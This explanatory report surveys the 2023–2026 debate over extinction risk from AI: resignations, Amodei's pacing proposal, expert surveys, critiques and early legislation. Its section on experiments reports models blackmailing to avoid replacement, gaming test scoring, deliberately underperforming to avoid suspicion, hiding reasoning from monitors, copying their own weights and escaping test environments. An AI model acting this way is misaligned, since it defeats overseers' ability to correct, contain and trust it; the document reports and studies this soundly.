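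### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in posts on X. He had spent three years working on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". About 100 million people saw the posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

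Coxon's main claim was that the people building AI, including his colleagues, earnestly thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press admitted to fear in private. He criticised both OpenAI, where he thought many people had not taken in what was at stake, and Anthropic, where he thought people understood it well but felt bound to race in case someone less careful won. He hoped US laboratories would agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reproduces his posts at length.

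Coxon described attitudes and did not reveal a hidden accident or a broken rule. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he feared what growing pressure would lead it to do. He had been there for only four months. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* adds that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had no financial reason to talk up the company's value.

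*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, quickly replied in public that Coxon was right about his colleagues' beliefs. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He thought today's chatbots posed a low extinction risk but worried about what would happen if AI systems began improving themselves. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan matters more than the claims about private fear, because he is responsible for much of the alignment work and is well placed to know whether a plan exists.

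### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his view. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatically loyal group. The agents did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned and more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

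He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
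3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its competitors. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator who works in the company's office can notice an incident that managers would rather not report, so governments would rely less on what companies choose to tell them. The arrangement is weaker while it remains voluntary, because a company can later ask the evaluators to leave.

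Amodei had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, and he believed that even an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. His argument is fair for alignment research but less convincing for the rest of the 2023 letter, whose signatories had wanted to use the time to write shared safety rules and arrange outside audits. Amodei now proposed much the same measures, and work on them could have begun three years earlier.

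The second step conflicts with competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Amodei wanted the US government to grant a waiver, but Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, pointed out that companies in Europe had nobody to ask for one. Because laws take time, Amodei also urged companies to start setting voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and supported tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He favoured pacing, or even a full pause, if governments enforced it, according to Devor in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*.

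Altman replied the same day in a post that Reece (2026) quotes in *Pacing the frontier*. He agreed about pacing the frontier and promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Two days later, Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent* reported, he supported a federal framework of safety requirements but did not think that companies needed to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. He explained that developers had designed their older safety policies around the release of a finished model. OpenAI was now drawing up explicit safety evaluations for use before any training run that it expected to increase capabilities significantly. Early evaluations matter because a dangerous agent can do harm during training or internal testing, as the summer had shown.

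He said that pacing did not mean stopping, but that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". According to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*, he named two ways AI could go very badly: people might lose control of the future to AI, or a single person or company might gain too much power. A slowdown negotiated only by the leading companies could reduce the first danger but worsen the second.

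Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk also expressed support. But Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would help against misuse, but not against AI systems escaping during internal testing.

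Governments were less receptive. President Trump accepted the need for some regulation but said a slowdown was unnecessary and would endanger America's lead over China. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the essay an attempt to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly. Two months earlier, Xi Jinping had publicly warned that AI must not evade human control. Both governments had therefore acknowledged that AI needed some control, but neither response brought the third step closer. Some readers also suspected that the essay was marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

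### Estimates of the probability of catastrophe

In the week of Coxon's resignation, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem an unreasonable estimate. He added that nobody knew how to estimate the risk, and at another time he called such figures wild guesses, according to IBTimes Australia. Coxon also gave 10% within a decade, and Hubinger gave more than 10%. In November the researcher Nikola Jurkovic put the risk to humanity at 50% by 2030, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026).

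Other well-known estimates concern different outcomes or depend on conditions. Amodei's range of 10 to 25% refers to a catastrophe for civilisation, which people could survive. Yudkowsky is close to certain of extinction, but only if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods. A person who expected governments to prevent that could agree with him and still give extinction a low overall probability.

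The two estimates also cover different time spans. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 1% a year (solving (1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.9 for the annual risk r), and a 50% chance over roughly four years would mean about 16% a year. Nobody in this debate thinks the risk is spread so evenly, since most of it would come with the arrival of superintelligence. But the calculation shows that Jurkovic and Hinton disagree by much more than the factor of five between their headline figures.

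These people had no record of past events from which to derive their numbers, and Hinton's caveat applies to all of them. The estimates show that several people with direct knowledge of the technology consider the risk far too large to ignore. But a regulator could not use the estimates as a risk limit, because two competent experts might disagree about whether the same model exceeds it.

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

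On 13 October a group of scientists asked organisations that develop, test or deploy models capable of cyberattacks to air-gap those models by default, which means physically or logically isolating them from the internet and other outside networks. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell.

An air gap makes a model much less useful, so the signatories also wanted an international body to set standards for safer ways of connecting models to networks. Whenever containment failed, developers would have to report the security incident to this body, which would eventually publish the reports. The signatories argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A month earlier, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic,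 had signed a White House accord on safety measures, but the accord had no formal means of enforcement.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mostly engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk. The signatories partly agreed with him. They described some of the breaches as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, and thought stronger barriers could have prevented them. Their proposal therefore does not depend on settling the argument about superintelligence, because someone who thinks the agents merely exploited careless engineering still has reason to want better containment and a public record of the failures.

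The proposed body would set standards and keep records. The three recommendations do not include the power to inspect or fine companies, so national governments would presumably have to enforce the standards.

### The Axios report of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

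According to the sources, more capable models have become better at earning their training rewards by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safety restrictions. One of the main ways researchers detect this is by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The sources also reported that the most advanced models show less of that reasoning, and that some have produced a misleading account that would satisfy a human monitor. If the sources are right, this method is becoming less reliable as models get better at cheating.

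Employees disagreed about the remedy. Some thought researchers could solve the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

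The sources were anonymous, and it is unclear from the report what share of the staff agrees with them. But they were more than a few disgruntled employees, and Hubinger had already said under his own name that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Representative Greg Casar called for the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz said that waiting until the next year to act would be indefensible, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

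### How the requests changed

| Date | Who signed or wrote | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | More than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers | A six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | More than 350 researchers and executives | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority |
| May 2024 | 25 scientists, in *Science* | Oversight bodies, incident reports and power to halt development |
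| June 2024 | 13 current and former company employees | Freedom to warn the public and regulators |
| October 2025 | More than 50,000 people | A ban on superintelligence until scientists and the public accept it |
| July 2026 | More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers | US support for tools to slow automated AI research |
| September 2026 | Amodei, with support from Altman | Evaluators inside companies, then agreed limits on progress |
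| October 2026 | 463 scientists from 34 countries | Air gaps, an international body and compulsory incident reports |

The Future of Life Institute's first letter, in 2015, mainly called for more research. Later requests moved towards inspection, reporting and enforceable limits, though not steadily. The pause letter already called for audits and regulators, and the ban proposed in 2025 is more sweeping than any of the joint requests of 2026.

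Verification became more central over the period. In 2023 the signatories asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, but no team was in place to verify it. In July 2026 the employees wanted to develop verification tools first, and Amodei made outside evaluators his first step. Incident reporting also became more prominent, because incidents had occurred by the autumn of 2026.

The scientists and the executives still disagree about relying on voluntary action. Altman was willing to start without a law, and Amodei wanted voluntary standards while governments prepared legislation. The scientists who wrote in October did not trust voluntary commitments to hold. The employees' statement and Amodei's three steps both propose slowing down, but neither includes a figure for how fast is too fast.

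## The evidence for the warnings and the case against them

Open letters are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe, because they include only people who chose to sign. Surveys are a better guide because they put the same questions to everyone in a defined group. Experiments test whether AI systems already behave in the ways the warnings predict. Some critics dispute the evidence from surveys and experiments, while others accept it but reject the conclusions.

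### Surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023 the research project AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people replied, 15% of those with working email addresses. The organisers offered each respondent $50.

They divided the respondents at random and gave each group a different version of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

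| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The figures cover both extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose power over their affairs, though they are often quoted as the probability of extinction alone.

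A median is the middle answer, so it doesn't show how much the answers differ. Suppose five experts answer 0, 0, 5, 50 and 90%, and another five answer 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6%. Both groups have a median of 5%, but only the second group is close to agreement. The survey looks more like the first group. On the general question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, and a minority of very high answers pulled the mean to three times the median. Many respondents also had mixed views. About 68% thought machines that could outperform people at every task would more likely be good than bad for humanity, yet nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

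AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the analysis covered 1,580 people, and the median answer to the general question had risen from 5% to 10%. The mean rose much less, to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. A more reliable result is that 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Respondents disagreed about what to do, with 34% saying they would feel most optimistic if AI progress sped up over the next five years and 34% if it slowed down.

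These answers predate the events of 2026. They also probably under-represent the staff of frontier developers, who now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from. Some insiders give much higher figures. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists estimates of about 50% with no time limit from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI if nobody regulates or slows the technology.

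Other surveys asked different questions, and their results are easy to misuse. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk in answer to an open-ended question about their main concern. But a person can think a disaster 10% likely and still worry more about something that is already happening. A panel of 272 experts assembled by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The panel's definition of catastrophe, given in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, includes any loss above $100 billion, so a cyberattack could meet it without killing anyone.

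### Wording, silence and track records

In the table above, the group asked about loss of control gave higher estimates than the group asked about AI in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI might end human power, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Describing a specific route to disaster apparently makes disaster seem more likely.

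The way a question is asked can change the answer enormously. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. The median was 5% among those who answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million among those who saw examples of the odds of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X". AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be more consistent, but their forecasts of dates also vary with the question. In 2023 they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to fill every occupation only by 2116.

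Low response rates cause a different problem, because people worried about AI may be more likely to answer. An audience at Harvard shows how strong such selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject were asked nearly the same question the researchers were asked. Their median answer before the event was between 40 and 60%.

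AI Impacts took precautions against this. Its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered one question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. The most persuasive check, reported in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. The 85% who did not reply may still be less worried than those who did, but a campaign by worried researchers does not explain the result.

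Experts who know the arguments about AI risk seem to be more worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little of the basic ideas in AI safety. Learning the arguments may convince experts, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them.

More basically, being good at building AI does not make someone good at predicting it. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast was that AI would need about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. It took about three, and by October 2026 OpenAI had published the collection of mathematical manuscripts that Klainerman cites. This error suggests that the researchers expected too little of the technology, but it does not show whether they were too calm about the danger, which also depends on how the systems behave and how people respond.

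### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts on various threats and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about political and economic events months or a few years ahead. The participants gave estimates, argued in teams for several months, and revised their estimates.

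The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% and 12%. Although the participants had incentives to persuade one another, hardly anyone changed their estimates. Opinions within the groups differed even more than the medians suggest. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the lowest 5% of extinction estimates were at most about one in a million, and the highest 5% were above 37%.

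When the institute checked the short-term forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had predicted that AI would first reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts had predicted 2030. It happened in July 2025. Participants whose short-term forecasts were more accurate did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, so the comparison doesn't show which group's extinction estimates to trust.

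The tournament and the surveys indicate that many well-informed people think the risk is far above what societies accept from other technologies, while many others think it is negligible. No known method of asking them resolves the disagreement.

### Experiments on misbehaviour

In the best-known experiment, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at an invented company. From the messages, the model could learn that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Instructions not to behave this way reduced the rate, but not to zero.

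This looks like premise 5 of the older argument, that an agent with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running. But the researchers had deliberately closed off the gentler ways of avoiding replacement. The result therefore shows that these models could choose blackmail, but it is nearly useless for estimating how often they would. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic wrote that it knew of no case in real use.

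METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, found misbehaviour in tests that were not designed to provoke it. It was testing how well OpenAI's o3 could carry out programming and research tasks. In 2025 METR reported that the model had exploited flaws in the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of AI research tasks, about 30%. On a broader set of tasks the rate was 0.7%, perhaps because the model had less information about how the scoring worked. METR also asked the model ten times whether this kind of cheating fitted what the user wanted, and it answered no every time, so confusion about the instructions does not explain the cheating.

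Later models have cheated more subtly. During a test, one of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, cites this example from Anthropic's own documentation. Such cheating matters to a regulator even if it harms nobody, because a test score may not measure what a model can do.

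Højmark and colleagues studied why models cheat. A model trained by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores its outputs, might learn to do the task its developers want done or to produce whatever the grader scores highly. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

The researchers separated them by changing what the model believed. They made two copies of a version of o3 from late in its training and trained each further on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to its supervisor. The copy that believed the grader rewarded completion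 broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy.

The same procedure gave 40% and 24% on a version from earlier in training, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on. Over 14 sets of programming tests, the model also increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, while comparisons that left the grader out changed little. In a separate experiment, a model that had been taught to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

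OpenAI never released these versions of o3, which had no safety training. The study therefore shows what training for capability does on its own, and a finished product may behave better. It supports premise 4, that an agent can end up with a goal its developers did not intend, better than any of the blackmail results. It offers less support for premise 5. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it treats reward as an end in itself or as a way to protect some other goal, and their experiment cannot tell which.

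### Whether the tests are too artificial

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers badly wanted the animals to talk, relied on striking anecdotes, and read meaning into gestures that had none. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar habits in studies of AI: too few control conditions, vague hypotheses, and words such as "scheming" that assume the conclusion. After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a professor at the Sorbonne, made a related complaint about the blackmail tests, saying that their conditions were artificial and highly controlled (Aliyeva, *Scientists warn AI could threaten humanity*).

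The criticism is fair to the blackmail study but less so to the later work, some of which seems to respond to it. Højmark and colleagues compare two copies of a model that differ only in what the researchers taught them about the grader, the kind of control Summerfield's group had asked for. METR came across cheating in tests of ordinary competence. In the summer of 2026, agents attacked real companies' systems, although this happened during testing.

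Artificial tests can also make models look better than they are. In one version of the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of runs where it wrote that it was probably being tested. Højmark and colleagues also saw models pick the answer that users would prefer because the models had recognised the choice as a test. A sceptic can reply that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why it acted, but this would not reassure a regulator who has to rely on test results.

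### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues published the second *International AI Safety Report*, the most authoritative summary of the evidence, on 3 February 2026, but most of its laboratory evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier. They concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that would make it possible. They described expert opinion on its likelihood as greatly divided.

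To escape human control, an AI system would have to hide its behaviour from the people overseeing it, carry out long plans without help, and keep operating when others tried to stop it. Researchers had seen partial forms of each ability. In one laboratory study, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers outside the laboratory, and agents lost track of long tasks. A system would also have to combine all these abilities over a long period, which nobody had observed.

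Bengio and colleagues also noted that the length of task agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that rate merely continued, agents in December 2026 would manage tasks 2.7 times as long as in February (2 to the power of 10/7). So anyone who quotes their finding that agents fail at long tasks as current is misusing it, because it describes agents in 2025.

In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described capabilities as insufficient for a loss of control, but it cited the February report for this, so it is not an independent assessment. By September some specialists disagreed. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human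 extinction warning*. He has since joined OpenAI's board. In November he spoke of a reasonable chance of a disaster or the overthrow of a government within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this view an outlier even among people who work on these risks.

Over the summer, agents got out of a restricted environment, which weakened part of the February conclusion. But people stopped them, and nothing has yet met the report's strict definition of loss of control.

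The series draws on experts who disagree about the warnings. Its November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), lists both Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is probably the most influential critic of the warnings.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may eventually transform the economy, but in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that this will take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners could buy electric motors long before they gained much from them, because they first had to rebuild their factories around the new source of power. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting those products adopted. A model's test score can jump in a month, but hospitals and power companies change only as fast as their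 staff, regulators and tolerance for mistakes allow.

This matters for control because a system's access limits the damage it can do. They argue that people will not put an AI agent in charge of anything important until it has proved reliable in less important jobs, and that one that misreads its instructions as badly as the imagined paperclip-maker would fail long before then. They also doubt that the model is the best place for defences. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but an email filter can catch the fraud when the message arrives. For agents, they recommend established computer security methods, such as giving each program the least access it needs.

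Second Thoughts' *Anecdotes Everywhere, Evidence Almost Nowhere* (2026) found very little clear effect of AI on the world at large. It put Anthropic's annual revenue at $47 billion, or 0.037% of the global economy, up from $1 billion at the start of 2025.

The best reply is that the most dangerous use of AI may not have to wait for hospitals and power companies to adopt it. A frontier developer can give a new model to its own researchers the day it is ready, without convincing any outside customer. In November 2026 METR published a report by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that the company's AI development was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, measured by scores on well-defined tests, and that help from AI models was the main cause. The summer's events also counted against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about trust, because the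 agents that caused the trouble were still in testing and had not earned anyone's trust.

However, the data behind METR's figure are mostly secret. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who found the report "missing too much". Doubling the speed at which test scores rise is also much less than an intelligence explosion.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already narrowed the dispute in November 2025, in a joint article with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could match people at nearly everything, and that a system that could do so would not be normal if it came soon. They also agreed that transparency and incident reports were valuable. They still disagreed about whether a system that capable was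 close. A year later, Mother Jones reported that some more sceptical observers had partly changed their minds.

### The limits of current designs

Yann LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the systems people are worried about are a dead end. A language model produces its output in small steps. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, and nothing corrects the error, the chance that n steps all succeed is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that chance is 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed a system that would instead learn how the physical world works and plan by predicting the results of its actions. Until someone builds such a system, he considers fears of superintelligence premature.

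He also rejects the idea that an intelligent machine would want power. In his view, people seek dominance because evolution made them social animals, and engineers don't have to give machines the same drive. They could give a machine objectives that keep it obedient, then improve them step by step, as they did with jet engines.

The calculation is right, but it assumes that errors are never corrected. An agent that runs its own code can detect when the code fails and try again. If it corrects 95% of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.05% per step, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises to about 61%. Agents have been completing steadily longer tasks, which suggests that something like this has happened.

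LeCun may still be right that today's methods will fall short of human-level AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 52% thought that AI matching a well-trained person across most intellectual work would need a fundamental breakthrough. But 22% of the same small sample thought such AI already existed. A breakthrough would not remove the danger, because the machine LeCun hopes for would plan towards objectives, and Omohundro's argument applies to machines that do. Russell made that argument to LeCun in a 2019 debate, using a robot that fetches coffee in place of Omohundro's chess player. LeCun has not publicly changed his mind, even after the incidents of 2026.

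### Present harms and the leap to extinction

Two days after the pause letter of March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential early critique of language models, published a reply. They accused the signatories of dwelling on imaginary futures while companies were exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the public with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They argued that regulators should deal with harms where both the company responsible and the people affected could be identified.

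Many researchers share these priorities. In the December 2024 survey, 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether concern about one risk reduces concern about others in experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it and no less worried about bias, misinformation and jobs. This result counters the claim about public attention, but not the stronger claim that lawmakers have time for only a few AI bills and will spend it on the wrong ones.

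There is also a gap between catastrophe and extinction. People live in many places, and some depend very little on modern infrastructure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a process able to wreck the world's institutions would still need another way to kill every survivor. Those who predict extinction often leave this step vague, or say that a superintelligence would think of something. The point is less important for lawmakers than it sounds, since an event far short of extinction would be reason enough to act.

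### The warnings as advertising

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of paradise and of doom are both hype, because each assumes that the product is immensely powerful. A company that calls its technology dangerous enough to end the world is also telling investors that the technology is very valuable. Aliyeva reports a related suspicion that such warnings let companies present themselves as the only ones competent to handle the danger.

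Marketing is a poor explanation for the warnings in general, because academics with nothing to sell give similar answers in anonymous surveys, and Turing and Wiener said much the same before there was an industry. IBTimes Australia quotes Coxon, who left Anthropic before his shares vested, as writing that the fear among his colleagues was "not a marketing stunt". Still, the companies have given critics some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic's leaders ask the public to take the speed of AI progress seriously, but the company keeps the best evidence of it private and decides which outsiders may see it. A company's motive to exaggerate is a good reason to demand evidence from it, but doesn't show that the company is wrong.

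### What would change people's minds

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend weeks on each other's arguments. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The gap remained even though each group knew the other's arguments and the two had broadly similar expectations for the next few years. The sceptics mostly thought that very powerful AI would take longer to arrive and that societies would adapt. When the question covered a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

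The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer. The best candidate it found was a judgement by independent evaluators that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that would have closed only a small part of the gap. Since then the arguments have become more specific, and at least four disputed facts are open to observation:

| Disputed fact | What would strengthen the warnings | What would weaken them |
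|---|---|---|
| Does AI speed up its own development? | Full company records in which each model shortens the time to the next advance | Records in which coding gets faster but advances do not, for lack of chips or good ideas |
| Does safety training remove bad goals? | Misbehaviour that persists in released models when they have no sign of a test | Rates that fall over several generations, including in tests the models do not recognise |
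| Can agents resist being stopped? | An agent that keeps running on outside computers despite serious efforts to remove it | Repeated failure by skilled testers to produce such an agent |
| Do people limit what agents can reach? | Companies that give agents control of critical systems before they have a safety record | Hospitals, banks and power companies that wait for one |

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Those at universities were more doubtful than those at frontier developers that it would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may have seen better evidence, or they may have joined because they already expected such growth.

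Each side can also explain away evidence against its view. Someone who expects a treacherous turn can treat good behaviour as a sign that the model is biding its time, and someone who expects slow adoption can dismiss any test score. Evidence from inside the companies, about what training does to a model's goals and how much of the research AI now does, would test both positions better. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most worried, as agreeing that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". The sceptics who complained about the redactions in METR's report also wanted more concrete evidence.

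## How legislators took up the warnings

Legislators began to respond within weeks of the pause letter of March 2023, and some quoted the warnings in official documents. Over the following years, signatories called for licences, audits and the power to halt development. The US states that passed frontier AI laws mostly settled for disclosure requirements, after long bargaining over the bills among companies, governors and the legislators who wrote them.

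### The first responses

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement appeared with his signature, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to withdraw the licence of any company that broke its safety standards. Senators said Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models. President Biden relied on voluntary promises from the leading companies and, in October 2023, on an executive order. Under the order, developers had to report their safety tests to the federal government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs.

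That month the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the extinction statement in a speech. Days later he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration imposed no duties, but the summit led to Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* and to a second meeting in Seoul, where companies made voluntary safety commitments.

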